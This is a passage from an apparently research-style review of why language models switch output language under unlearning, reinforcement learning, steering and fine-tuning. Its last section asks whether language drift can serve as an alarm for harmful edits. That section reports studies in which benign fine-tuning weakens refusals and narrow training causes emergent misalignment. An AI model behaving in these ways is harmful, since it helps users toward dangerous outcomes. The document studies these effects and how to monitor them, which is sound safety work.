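| Llama 3.2 3B | Thai | 58.3% | 74.6% | 94.2% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Japanese | 56.0% | 62.6% | 97.0% | 96.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Ukrainian | 34.8% | 39.7% | 98.8% | 99.3% |
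| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Thai | 36.6% | 68.3% | 87.2% | 8.3% |

When the original language collapsed, the model switched to English. OLMo 2, which was trained mostly on English text, did this in all five languages. In Llama's Ukrainian run, English took over between steps 100 and 250, and accuracy jumped during the same period. In one example, the model got a problem wrong in Ukrainian at step 100 and solved it in English at step 200.

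This looks like a return to the model's strongest language. But accuracy can rise a lot without a collapse, since Llama improved almost as much in Thai as in Ukrainian while still writing mostly in Thai. It isn't clear why Llama collapsed in Ukrainian and Qwen in Thai.

Training on harder problems can make a model switch languages. After 2,000 training steps on Korean GSM8K alone, 94.0% of the words in Qwen's reasoning were Korean. When the researchers added harder problems, also in Korean, the share fell to 14.5%. Accuracy on a Korean version of MATH500 was 46.7% with the harder problems and 27.1% without them. Some of that gain must come from practice on harder mathematics rather than from the use of English.

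GRPO can reinforce English reasoning only if the model produces some. If a model has a 3% chance of starting an attempt in English, about 39% of groups of 16 will contain at least one such attempt. If an English attempt solves a problem that the others in its group fail, its advantage will be large. However, many systems sample only from the most probable tokens, which can rule out a rare English opening. When the researchers restricted Llama's sampling during its Ukrainian training to the tokens that made up the top 80% of the probability, 81.9% of the words stayed Ukrainian, but accuracy reached only 64.2%, compared with 70.9% without the restriction.

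Other remedies had a similar drawback. A language consistency reward kept Llama's reasoning in Ukrainian but reduced the gain in accuracy. Training on four languages at once kept 79.6% of the words in Ukrainian, with an accuracy of 63.5%. Training on only Ukrainian and Korean left the model reasoning in English.

Finished models can change language in the same way as problems get harder. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) told five reasoning models to reason and answer in the language of the question. They used PolyMath, a benchmark with four levels of difficulty, in eight languages. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1:

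| Language | Reasoning in that language, easiest level | Second level | Accuracy, easiest level | Second level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 97.9% | 1.6% | 47.5% | 50.9% |
| Swahili | 89.9% | 1.9% | 4.5% | 35.7% |

In the Swahili test, the model did far better on high-school and university problems than on the easier school ones, apparently because it had stopped reasoning in Swahili on the harder problems. The two levels contain different problems, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much the change of language helped. But it is hard to see another reason why the model would do better on the harder ones.

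Newer models differ widely in how often they reason and answer in the language of the problem. OLMo 3 7B Think gave its final answers to Chinese problems in Chinese 77.6% of the time at the easiest difficulty level but only 13.9% at the next. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking never reasoned in Arabic about Arabic problems. Yet in all eight languages, the model gave at least 90% of its final answers to the hardest problems in the requested language. A user who saw only these answers would have little reason to suspect that the reasoning was in another language.

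### Whether the mixture itself helps

To test whether a model benefits from mixing languages, Li and colleagues blocked QwQ-32B-Preview from using any English words while it worked on the Chinese version of MATH500. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, or about 28 of the 500 problems (p = 0.0017).

Some of that loss may come from the blocking itself. If the model is about to write "undefined" and can't, it has to use a less likely word, which may make the rest of the sentence worse. A useful control would block equally probable words at random, in either language.

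The same method had the opposite effect on 118 fill-in-the-blank problems from the Gaokao, China's college entrance examination, where the model did better when it could use only Chinese. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model being better at such problems in Chinese, probably because most of the examples in its training data were in Chinese.

The unrestricted scores support that explanation. On MATH500, the model solved 92.6% of the English versions, with almost no mixing, and 90.6% of the Chinese ones. On the Gaokao problems, it solved 84.3% of the English versions and 87.7% of the Chinese ones. So blocking English lowered accuracy where the model was stronger in English and raised it where the model was stronger in Chinese, as we would expect if the benefit came from access to the stronger language and not from the mixture.

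Wang and colleagues found further evidence for the same conclusion when they restricted three distilled models to particular scripts while the models reasoned about logic puzzles. Scripts are easier to control than languages, since languages such as English and French share characters. Reasoning in the Latin alphabet improved accuracy on Hindi questions by between 44% and 115% in relative terms. Accuracy on Arabic and Japanese questions also improved when the models reasoned in Latin or Chinese characters, and it was lowest when they had to reason in the question's own script.

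For questions in English, French and Chinese, restricting the models to the script of the question made little difference to their accuracy, but restricting them to a different script reduced it. Allowing both Latin and Chinese characters was no better than allowing just one of the two, which suggests that mixing is not valuable in itself.

Some individual switches may still help. Li and colleagues report that QwQ's reasoning often used short English words that were more precise or took fewer tokens, such as "undefined", which is one token in English and two in Chinese. The model also used English for technical terms such as "Pythagorean identity" and stock phrases such as "wait a minute". Sometimes it changed language completely when it was stuck, but it often still failed to solve the problem.

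To find which language switches were useful, the researchers generated a full solution with and without each one. They counted a switch as helpful if only the solution with it was correct, and harmful if only the solution without it was correct. Of 2,670 natural and artificial switches on the Gaokao problems, 14% were helpful, 10% were harmful and 76% made no difference. Most switches therefore look like by-products, at least on these problems.

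They then trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict from the model's activations which kind of switch was coming. The probe also received the direction of the switch, whether it was natural, and how evenly the model's predictions were divided between the two languages. As the model generated a new solution, the system blocked switches that the probe classified as harmful and forced ones that it classified as helpful.

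This raised accuracy by an average of 1.62 points on MATH500 and 2.92 on the Gaokao problems. Two thirds of the interventions on Gaokao encouraged English, although Chinese was the stronger language there, so the probe wasn't just selecting the stronger language. But the gains amount to very few extra correct answers. Each Gaokao test set contained about 24 problems, so 2.92 points is less than one problem per test. On AIME, which has 30 problems, the reported gain of 3.33 points is one problem.

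If mixing is a useful skill, training on good examples of it should also improve a model. Son, Yang and colleagues, in *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, fine-tuned models on Korean questions with reasoning that deliberately switched between Korean and English. This worked better than reasoning in a single language. In their design, English anchors the reasoning, while Korean limits translation errors. The result suggests that mixing can help when each language has a clear purpose.

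Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, found no such benefit. They fine-tuned three reasoning models in seven languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba. One training set contained language switches that a strong multilingual model had made naturally. Another contained random switches, created by translating some steps of English reasoning. The natural switches changed accuracy by 0.16 points and the random ones by 0.25, neither distinguishable from zero. These datasets were much smaller than the Korean one, so the models may not have had enough examples to learn when to switch.

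### Dense switching and hard questions

Lin and Jurgens also looked for features of mixed reasoning that go with right answers. They collected about 14,000 traces from 17 models in 23 languages, a dataset they call CORE. They used half of it to develop a classification of switches and the other half to compare switching with accuracy. They measured density as the share of neighbouring words at which the language changes:

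$$\text{density}=\frac{\text{number of language changes}}{\text{number of words}-1}$$

In CORE, density had no significant relation to accuracy. Lin and Jurgens then built ENCORE, a larger collection of training data and test questions. The three original models and their 120 fine-tuned versions gave 80,532 responses to its test questions, and the responses with denser switching were more likely to be wrong. If a response had a 50% chance of being right, one with a density one standard deviation higher had a chance of about 46%.

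However, a more even balance of languages was associated with right answers. The two results are compatible, because a trace that starts in Chinese and changes to English halfway through is balanced but switches only once. Reasoning mostly in English had the strongest association with right answers. The same 50% chance would rise to about 66% if English dominated instead of the prompt's language. So a model that switches to English and stays there seems to do better than one that keeps switching back and forth.

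The ENCORE result does not by itself show that dense switching harms reasoning, because models mix languages more on harder problems, which they are also more likely to get wrong. Wang and colleagues found that entropy generally rose as the number of characters in a logic puzzle increased from two to eight. It also rose from school to university mathematics. In a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, it was 0.11 for elementary questions and 0.39 for college ones.

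An invented example shows how much difficulty alone could distort the comparison. Suppose that dense switching has no effect on accuracy, but is more common on hard questions:

| | Densely mixed traces | Right | Other traces | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 72 (90%) |
| Hard questions | 80 | 24 (30%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| Total | 100 | 42 (42%) | 100 | 78 (78%) |

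Densely mixed traces are correct 36 percentage points less often than other traces overall, even though they are just as accurate on each kind of question.

Lin and Jurgens allow for this by including a separate term for each question in their statistical model, along with terms for the language and the language model. This removes differences in the questions' average difficulty, but not all the effects of difficulty, because a question may be unusually hard for one model in one language. A single attempt can also go wrong early and lead the model to switch languages, as Li and colleagues saw when QwQ was stuck. In that case, the failure would cause the switching rather than result from it.

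The direction of the correlation also varies across studies. *x1* (2026), a study of models that learn to choose their reasoning language, found that more mixing within a trace correlated with better results on multilingual mathematics. Such correlations can't show whether mixing helps. Experiments that add or remove particular switches are more informative, and so far they show small effects.

### How much accuracy the user's language costs

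Blocking words while a model solves a problem may exaggerate how much using one language hurts performance, because the model has not been trained under that restriction. *ReasonXL* (2026) took two models that reasoned only in English and trained them to reason in another European language, first with fine-tuning and then with GRPO. Fine-tuning made them less accurate, but GRPO recovered most or all of the loss. Both models matched or exceeded their original overall performance when they reasoned in German or Italian, and came close in Spanish and French.

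In the broadest comparison, Dobler and colleagues trained nine models with up to 8 billion parameters on tasks in 11 languages. Some versions earned the language reward for reasoning in English, and others for reasoning in the prompt's language. In the training languages, the versions that reasoned in English were more accurate on average, but only by 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the model.

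The gap was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese and German, which again suggests that models gain from reasoning in a stronger language. Some gaps were much larger than the averages. Google's Gemma 3 1B scored more than ten points higher on easy mathematics in Spanish, Thai and Swahili when it reasoned in English. Dobler and colleagues could train a model to reason in the prompt's language only if it already did so in at least 2.5% of its attempts, since GRPO can't reinforce something the model never does.

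Rewarding a model for using the prompt's language can itself lead to switches if the training covers only one language. When Dobler and colleagues trained a model only in Thai, for example, it could earn the reward either by following the prompt's language or by always reasoning in Thai. English-only fine-tuning leaves the same ambiguity. On prompts in languages not used in their training, the single-language models reasoned in the training language 51% of the time and in the prompt's language only 35% of the time. Models trained on all 11 languages consistently used the prompt's language, even when that language wasn't used in the training.

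## What the switches show about shared representations

When Qwen2 answered a Korean question by writing in Chinese that Rick Thomas was born in Mexico, it changed the language but kept the fact. Such cases suggest an argument that starts from the observation that an answer can keep its meaning when its language changes. It follows that a model can vary meaning and language separately, and from this that its languages share a space of meaning, though each step is open to objections.

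### From a switch to a shared space

Switching languages often preserves only part of the meaning. After unlearning, Llama 3.1 answered English questions mostly in Spanish. Hwang and colleagues' judge found the right fact in 83% of the model's answers about people it was supposed to remember, compared with 89% when the questions were also in Spanish. Steering preserved the facts less reliably, even in Srivastav's best-preserved group of answers.

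Other cases have no correct answer to compare with, or the content clearly changed. The message that Opus 4.6 answered in Russian has no single correct reply. During reinforcement learning, one model got a problem wrong in Ukrainian and later solved it in English, so the switch came with different reasoning.

Even a language switch that preserves the answer perfectly shows only that language can change without changing meaning. The two are independent only if meaning can also change while the language stays the same.

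A more serious objection is that the model may store the same fact separately in each language. Hwang and colleagues taught their models every profile in five languages, so a Chinese answer could come from a memorised Chinese sentence with no internal connection to the English one. In a control where the profiles were memorised only in English, Qwen2 hardly ever switched languages. This result fits separate storage but doesn't rule out a shared store.

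The last step is also uncertain, because a model could vary meaning and language separately without having one space for all languages. It might have a separate route for each ordered pair, such as German to Italian or French to Chinese. With 11 languages, that would take 11 × 10 = 110 routes. A shared space would need only 22, one in and one out for each language, but needing fewer routes doesn't prove that training produces a shared space.

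### Changing the concept and the language separately

Activation patching provides a better test because researchers choose both the concept and the language. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) patched activations in Llama 2 7B in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, the later version of *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?* They used pairs of translation prompts, such as one to translate the German word for "book" into Italian and another to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. For 200 pairs with different concepts, they copied the activation at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

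Patching the last token produced three of the four possible combinations. The fourth came from patching the last token of the word to be translated, at a chosen layer and all later ones.

| Where they patched | Most probable answer | Concept | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, one layer from 0 to 11 | 柠檬 | Lemon | Chinese |
| Last token, one layer from 12 to 16 | *limone* | Lemon | Italian |
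| Last token, one layer from 17 to 31 | *libro* | Book | Italian |
| Word to be translated, starting at any layer from 0 to 15 | 书 | Book | Chinese |

The intervention in the second row changes the language but not the concept, and the one in the last row changes the concept but not the language. This is much stronger evidence that the two are independent than an unplanned switch is, but the model could still have a separate route for each pair of languages.

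To test that possibility, Dumas and colleagues took activations for the same concept from five prompts with different pairs of languages and patched in their average. Suppose that each activation is the sum of a shared meaning $m$ and a language part $l_i$, as in the earlier flower example. The average is then

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(m+l_i)=m+\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}l_i$$

Averaging across languages preserves the meaning while blending the language parts together. The average made the correct Chinese word more probable than a patch from a single prompt did. It should have confused the model if the model needed a specifically German or Dutch version of "book". Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages brought no such gain. Five other models, including Llama 3 8B and the more multilingual Aya 23 8B, also improved with averaging across languages.

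This result doesn't require the five representations to have an identical core. Suppose a model had five separate vectors for "book", of the same length and each with a cosine of 0.8 to the others. Their average would have a cosine of 0.92 with every one of them, so it would be closer to each than they are to one another. The model could probably use this average without having a single common vector. The languages would still share a geometry, but in a weaker sense.

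The averages also carried enough meaning for the model to write full definitions. When Dumas and colleagues patched them into a prompt that asked for one, the model's definitions were about as close to those in a reference dictionary as when it was prompted with the word itself. But these experiments used simple, mostly concrete words, and Dumas and colleagues note that they did not test words that may have no counterpart in other languages, such as *Waldeinsamkeit*, German for the feeling of being alone in the woods.

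### How far the sharing extends

*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) applied the averaging test to 398 nouns and 26 training checkpoints of EuroLLM 1.7B, a model built mainly for European languages. In the French-to-English test, the patch was an average over 42 language pairs, none of which included French or English. From early in training, such averaged patches worked at least as well as ordinary translation for most target pairs.

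The researchers also tried patches from a prompt that just copied an English word. If the shared space were really English, these patches should have worked best for every output language. They did work best at first when the output was English, but the multilingual average did as well or better when it was Chinese or Russian. That average still helped English output most, Chinese less and Russian least, so the shared space isn't equally accessible to all the languages.

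Some of the improvement came from a change in behaviour rather than better translation. The French word *avocat* can mean "lawyer" or "avocado". Without a patch, the model sometimes chose "avocado". Patching in the average over other languages made it choose "attorney", the answer in the test set. Averaging removes a double meaning that exists in only one language, which may also explain part of the gain that Dumas and colleagues found. For the rarest concepts, patching made translation from French and Spanish into English less accurate.

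Qian and Scherrer extended the test from words to sentences. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activation in each patch into features active for at least 90% of sentences in a language pair and features specific to a few sentences. At layer 16 of Gemma 3, removing the sentence-specific features never weakened the switch to English, and in one language pair it raised the share of English outputs from 39% to 84%. At layer 28, the same removal lowered translation quality by 18.5 points on chrF++. Removing a similar amount of randomly chosen features did more damage at both layers. So the part of an activation that changes the language is at least partly distinct from the part that carries the sentence. The autoencoders for Qwen and Llama were too inaccurate for this test.

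The order in which language and content take effect seems to depend on the task. In the word experiment, Italian took effect before the concept. In Qian and Scherrer's sentences, English came before the content, but the choice between closely related languages came after it. Dumas and colleagues cite a study of factual recall by Fierro and colleagues in which the concept came before the language. Language and meaning could be independent in all of these tasks, but intervening at the same layer might change only the language in one task and both language and meaning in another.

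The parts of a model that determine the output language may also be shared across languages. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) patched individual attention heads, the parallel units that bring in information from earlier tokens, in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Many of the same heads affected the output language whether it was French, German, Italian or Spanish. These are all western European languages, so the result may not extend to Chinese or Arabic. *Translation Heads* (2026) also starts from the hypothesis that choosing the language and conveying the sentence are separate parts of translation.

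The evidence is more mixed for longer reasoning. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) had five models solve grade-school math problems in six languages and kept, for each model, only the problems it solved in all six. They trained autoencoders that describe each activation with 128 active features and counted how many of these were active in both languages of a pair.

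The share was 87–96% in Gemma 3 4B but 4–6% in Llama 3.2 3B. In two Qwen3 models, it rose from 11–15% in the earliest layers tested to 50–62% in the deepest. All the answers were correct, so models can give the same answer in several languages with either a lot of sharing or very little.

The low figure for Llama could be partly an artefact, since an autoencoder may learn separate features for one concept in two languages. Bogdanov and Huang therefore trained a second set of autoencoders that also rewarded similar features for the same problem. This raised the similarity between languages in Llama by as much as 0.67 on the same zero-to-one measure that Hwang and colleagues used, centred kernel alignment. To see whether the features had become interchangeable, they swapped the values of shared features between languages and measured the effect on the next-token distribution:

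$$\text{disruption per feature}=\frac{\text{KL}_{\text{between languages}}-\text{KL}_{\text{within a language}}}{\text{number of features swapped}}$$

The KL divergence between the distributions before and after the swap measures how much the swap disrupts the model. The new autoencoders reduced this disruption at all 25 Qwen layers, but at only 7 of 17 Llama layers and none of the 16 Gemma layers. Two languages can therefore look geometrically similar without being interchangeable. Hwang and colleagues rely on geometric similarity alone to explain why Qwen2 switches to Chinese and Llama 3.1 to Spanish, so this result weakens their explanation.

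### Where the switches lead

The patching results make it likely that models represent simple concepts in a space shared across languages, but they don't explain which language a model switches to. The table compares the resulting languages for four kinds of intervention.

| Intervention | Model | Language of the prompt | Destination | Account it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating the language axis at the last layer | Qwen 3.5 2B | Chinese | English | Leaning space |
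| Unlearning English answers | Qwen2 7B | English, German, Russian or Korean | Chinese | Neutral or leaning space |
| Unlearning English answers | Llama 3.1 8B | English | Spanish | Neutral or leaning space |
| Fine-tuning, probably on mismatched pairs | Claude Opus 4.6, early checkpoints | English | Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish | Persistent language |
| Reinforcement learning | OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Korean, Ukrainian and Thai, among others | English | Leaning space, weakly |

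After an intervention, a model might switch to the strongest language that the intervention hasn't suppressed. If English is the Qwen models' strongest language and Chinese their second strongest, this would explain why they switch to English after ablation and reinforcement learning but to Chinese after English unlearning. English can't be the universal default, because the models in the unlearning and fine-tuning cases switched away from it.

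That rule fails for Opus 4.6, whose early checkpoints switched to five different languages depending on the prompt. It also doesn't explain why Llama 3.1 usually kept answering German questions in German while Qwen2 answered them in Chinese.

A default may also depend on which languages are plausible in context. Martins and Dunn gave Llama 3.2 1B sentences that are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). From layer 4 onward, the activations tended to lie closer to the average for Spanish. Martins and Dunn also cite earlier work in which a Llama model adapted to Chinese reasoned mainly in Chinese, whatever the language of the prompt.

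The four kinds of intervention therefore support different accounts of representation. Ablation fits the leaning-space account because English appears when the signal for Chinese is missing. Unlearning fits any shared space in which blocking the route to English leaves a route to another language open, but it doesn't show whether that space is neutral. In Opus 4.6, descriptions of the activations included the name of the eventual language long before the model wrote in it, which fits a persistent representation of language. But the model was reading English text at the time, and the language named was the one it attributed to the user.

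Language switches that arise from reinforcement learning provide the least evidence about shared representations, because a model that solves more problems in English will drift toward English even if its languages share very little of their representations.

### Explanations without a shared space

Token frequency could explain several of the languages that models switch to. If an intervention destroys the evidence about which language to use, a model may default to the language it saw most often in training. For Qwen2 with English suppressed, that would probably be Chinese. Hwang and colleagues' measure also puts Chinese closest to English in Qwen2, so frequency and distance predict the same switch. Frequency can't explain why the Chinese answers were correct, but the model could have drawn them from Chinese sentences it had memorised separately. Together, these explanations account for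 Qwen2's switches without assuming that the two languages share representations of meaning.

Response habits from fine-tuning are another possible cause. Hwang and colleagues started from instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2 and Llama 3.1, which may already have learned to prefer certain languages when uncertain. In Opus 4.6, the mismatched training pairs are the most likely cause. But Qian and Scherrer found a default to English in three models that had only been pretrained, so fine-tuning habits aren't necessary for it.

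A guess about the user explains why Opus 4.6 switched into a variety of different languages, but it doesn't explain ablation well, since the model there answered a Chinese prompt in English.

None of these alternatives (token frequency, response habits and guesses about the user) explains why patching in an activation from a German-to-Italian prompt can make a model write the Chinese word for "book". The patching results are therefore the main evidence for shared meaning, and the switches on their own add little.

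### An experiment to separate the explanations

The existing cases differ in model, prompts and intervention all at once. A better experiment would measure the distances between one model's languages, then apply several interventions to that model with the same set of prompts.

Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, ran a similar experiment that measured accuracy. They gave Llama 3.1 8B mathematics questions in 12 languages, each preceded by worked examples in English, and steered the examples toward the language of the question. They also tried the vectors of other languages, ranked by cosine distance at layer 10.

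| Vector added to the English examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.0% |
| The question's own language | 65.9% |
| The closest other language | 63.6% |
| The most distant language | 62.1% |
| Random, same size | 62.4% |

The distance between languages in the model seems to matter, though results for the closest and most distant languages differ by only about 15 answers out of 1,008. These distances don't always follow language families. Swahili was the closest language to Basque, and the Swahili vector made the model worse at Basque questions. An experiment on switching should measure distances in the model rather than assume them from language families.

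It should also use languages for which distance and frequency predict different destinations. EuroLLM would be a good choice because its developers have published the approximate share of each language in its training data. English made up half of the text for the first 90% of training, while Finnish and Estonian, which are closely related, each made up about 1%. Researchers could teach the model invented facts, some in every language and some only in Finnish, and then make it unlearn the Finnish answers. If Estonian proves to be the closest language to Finnish, the explanations predict different results:

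| Explanation | Expected destination | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared space, nearest language | Estonian | The model switches to English instead |
| Token frequency | English | The model switches to Estonian |
| Response habits | The language favoured in fine-tuning | The pretrained model switches in the same way |
| Guess about the user | The language that clues in the prompt suggest | Changing the clues makes no difference |
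| Separate stores | A language in which the model learned the fact | Facts taught only in Finnish appear in Estonian |

Before unlearning, the researchers would need to check that the model can give the Finnish-only facts in Estonian when asked. If it can't, they could learn nothing about the switch from the absence of those facts afterwards.

The researchers should then use the same prompts after ablation, reinforcement learning and steering toward an unrelated trait, with matched random controls for ablation and steering. If the model switches to Estonian after unlearning but to English after ablation, the distance between languages can't be the whole explanation. Unlearning and reinforcement learning change the weights, which may move the languages closer together or further apart, so the researchers would need to measure the distances again at several checkpoints.

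## Whether language drift can warn of an off-target edit

An edit (here, any intervention) that accidentally changes the output language already has an off-target effect. A stronger proposal is that language drift can also reveal other harm, such as a weaker tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Running a language detector takes little compute, so developers could check for drift after every edit and save slower tests for the edits that cause it.

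To be a useful warning, drift must usually appear when an edit has done unintended harm and usually be absent when the edit is sound. It must also appear at a lower steering strength or an earlier training step than the harm does in more demanding tests. There is some evidence on the first two conditions and almost none on the third.

### Harm without drift

Two cases support using language drift as a warning. Qwen2's Chinese answers to English questions showed that unlearning had left in place facts it was meant to remove, and the Russian reply from Opus 4.6 led Anthropic to faulty training data. But we know about these cases because the switches were striking, so they can't show how often a fault comes with a switch. In the unlearning experiment, the method removed no more from Llama 2 than from Qwen2, but Llama 2 almost always answered in the language of the question, so a language check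 would have missed its failure.

Fine-tuning provides a broader test, because it can weaken a model's safety training even when the data is harmless and unrelated to safety. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six small models on 1,000 harmless questions and answers, in English or one of eight translations. They then gave each model 440 requests for harmful help. Before fine-tuning, Google's Gemma 3 1B complied with 30.2% of the English requests. It complied with 65.5% of them after fine-tuning on English data, 72.0% after Portuguese data and 76.8% after Hindi data.

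Hawkins and colleagues saw some models answer English requests in the language of their fine-tuning data, but only in a few cases, and less often in larger models. So few answers can't account for a rise of about 40 points, so most of the harmful answers must have been in English. For example, a version of Llama 3.2 1B fine-tuned on Chinese data gave a harmful answer in English to an English request in all three runs. The tests in other languages are less informative about drift because the researchers translated every answer into English before scoring it.

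Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, found harm that an English-only test would have missed. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. They gave it 291 harmful requests in each of several languages and scored the answers with a guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The share of Korean answers flagged as unsafe rose from 5.2% to 17.9%. They detected no change in the English share, which was 6.9% before fine-tuning. The Korean share rose about as much when the training data contained no Korean.

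The guard's estimate of the harm was too high. It measured a rise of 14.1 percentage points, while three native Korean speakers found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4. The speakers were from outside the team and read answers from one training run without knowing which model had written them. Nikkumbh and colleagues don't report how many of the answers were in Korean, but they have published the answers from the main experiment, so a language detector could show whether the harmful ones stayed in the language of the request.

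Emergent misalignment is a more extreme form of unintended harm, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave dangerously on unrelated ones. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used training data that included bad medical advice and insecure code. A judge scored how harmful each answer was and set aside refusals, code and incoherent text. The judge had no category for answers in the wrong language, so the scores can't show whether the harmful answers switched languages.

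There is little reason to expect misalignment to make a model switch languages. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment*, a study of the Tiny Aya models, found that harmful training in English alone caused misalignment in all eight languages tested, though unevenly. The study attributes this partly to a misalignment direction that the languages appear to share. Pushing a model along a shared direction need not move it from one language to another.

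Two other routes to misalignment also seem to have little to do with language, since both teach the model to say the wrong thing, which it can do in any language. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned models on examples of behaviour appropriate in one context but not in another. On questions about gender equality, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues found in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* that training a model to stop refusing requests in one domain can cause misalignment in others.

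### Drift without harm

Unedited models also switch languages, as Nie and colleagues found with Llama 3 8B. Comparing the edited model with the unedited one controls for this, but only if both models get the same prompts.

The prompts matter because a change in the text around a question can cause drift by itself. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Li, Xu and Xie (2025), in *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, kept the question, instructions and worked examples in one language and varied only the language of the retrieved passages. For Chinese questions, 92.0% of the answers were in Chinese when the passages were also in Chinese, but 68.4% were when the passages were in English. A company that monitored live traffic would see a similar fall if its search engine began to return more English pages,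 even if its model had not changed.

Many of the drifted answers were still faithful to the source. When the researchers translated Llama 3 8B's drifted answers back into Chinese, their average ROUGE overlap with the reference answers rose from 0.182 to 0.263. When they sorted drifted answers by type, between 55% and 74% mainly involved a name with a different spelling or transliteration, which is weak evidence that something has gone wrong inside the model.

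Drift can occur even when answers improve. In the same study, adding worked examples to prompts with Russian questions raised the ROUGE score from 0.193 to 0.373 but lowered the share of answers in Russian from 99.1% to 89.5%. The examples were also in Russian, so they can't have caused the drift by introducing another language.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model use less of the prompt's language without lowering its accuracy. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* tested Qwen 2.5 1.5B on general-knowledge questions in Korean after training it on Korean mathematics. The version trained only on easy problems scored 31.5%, and 71.6% of the words in its reasoning were Korean. The version that also trained on harder problems scored 33.4%, but only 23.4% of the words in its reasoning were Korean.

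Whether that is harmless depends on the user. Someone who wants only the answer gains slightly, while a Korean teacher who wants to check the reasoning loses a lot. But as a test for damage to the model's abilities, an alarm based on language would have flagged the better version.

### How often an alarm would be right

Nobody has measured how often harmful edits and sound edits each cause drift, so the rates in this example are invented. Suppose 10 of 100 edits are harmful, and drift appears in 6 of those and in 9 of the 90 sound ones.

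| | Drift | No drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful edits | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Sound edits | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Of the 15 edits followed by drift, 6 (40%) are harmful. Drift is six times as common after a harmful edit as after a sound one, but most of these warnings are false because there are so many more sound edits. The absence of drift is only mildly reassuring, since it lowers the chance that an edit is harmful from 10% to 4.7% (4 in 85).

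Such an alarm could still help a developer decide what to test first. If the developer had time to test only 15 of the 100 edits in full, testing the ones with drift would find six harmful edits, while testing 15 at random would find one or two. The other four harmful edits would go untested, so a developer who must avoid releasing even one would still have to test all 100.

The result also depends on how common harmful edits are. If $h$ is the share of edits that are harmful, and drift follows 60% of harmful edits and 10% of sound ones, the chance that an alarm is right is

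$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{drift})=\frac{0.6\,h}{0.6\,h+0.1\,(1-h)}$$

An edit that causes language drift has a 72% chance of being harmful if 30% of all edits are harmful, but only a 5.7% chance if 1% are. A team that usually makes safe edits would therefore soon learn to ignore this warning.

A test can also miss drift because it is too small. If a model switches languages in a share $p$ of its answers, the chance of seeing no switch in $n$ independent answers is $(1-p)^n$. With 300 answers, this is 5% when $p$ is about 1%:

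$$(1-0.01)^{300}\approx 0.05$$

Even after 300 answers without a switch, the true rate could plausibly be 1%, or 10,000 switches in a million conversations. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 answers. Both figures are for independent answers. Ten answers to each of 30 prompts are not independent, because some prompts are much more likely than others to cause a switch.

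### Whether drift comes before the harm

A measure can detect failures very well and still be useless for warning of them. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) shows this with repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. One alarm in the paper fires only on the last token of a response that has hit the limit. It separates looping responses from healthy ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999 for Apertus 8B, where 1 is perfect. But by the time it fires, the loop has already filled the rest of the response.

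The better alarms were linear probes that read the model's activations at every token. The researchers set each alarm's threshold in advance, to fire on at most 5% of healthy responses, and recorded when it first fired. In Apertus, the probe first fired before the loop began in 66% of the loops it caught, typically by 172 tokens. In Mistral 7B, it fired before the loop in only 26%, and the typical alarm came 108 tokens after the loop had begun. The Mistral probe still caught 99% of the loops, so a test that ignored timing would not have shown how late its alarms were.

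To test language drift in the same way, researchers would need to increase an edit's strength gradually and measure both drift and harm at every step. If $s_{\text{drift}}$ is the lowest strength at which they detect drift and $s_{\text{harm}}$ the lowest at which they detect harm, the lead is

$$\text{lead}=s_{\text{harm}}-s_{\text{drift}}$$

The lead is positive if drift appears before the harm, and so can warn of it, and negative if the harm comes first. For training, the number of steps would replace the edit's strength. The comparison is fair only if the two tests use similar resources, because a test with 10,000 prompts will detect a small change sooner than one with 100.

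No study appears to have tested whether language drift can warn of an off-target edit, although several have measured part of what such a test needs. Kialy and colleagues recorded the output language at six steering strengths but not whether steering did other harm. SteeringSafety measures other harm but not the output language. Hwang and colleagues varied the strength of unlearning and measured both language and forgetting, but Qwen2 had already switched languages completely on English questions at the weakest setting. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* tracks language and accuracy throughout training, but accuracy rose as the language drifted, so the drift did not coincide with any harm it could have warned of.

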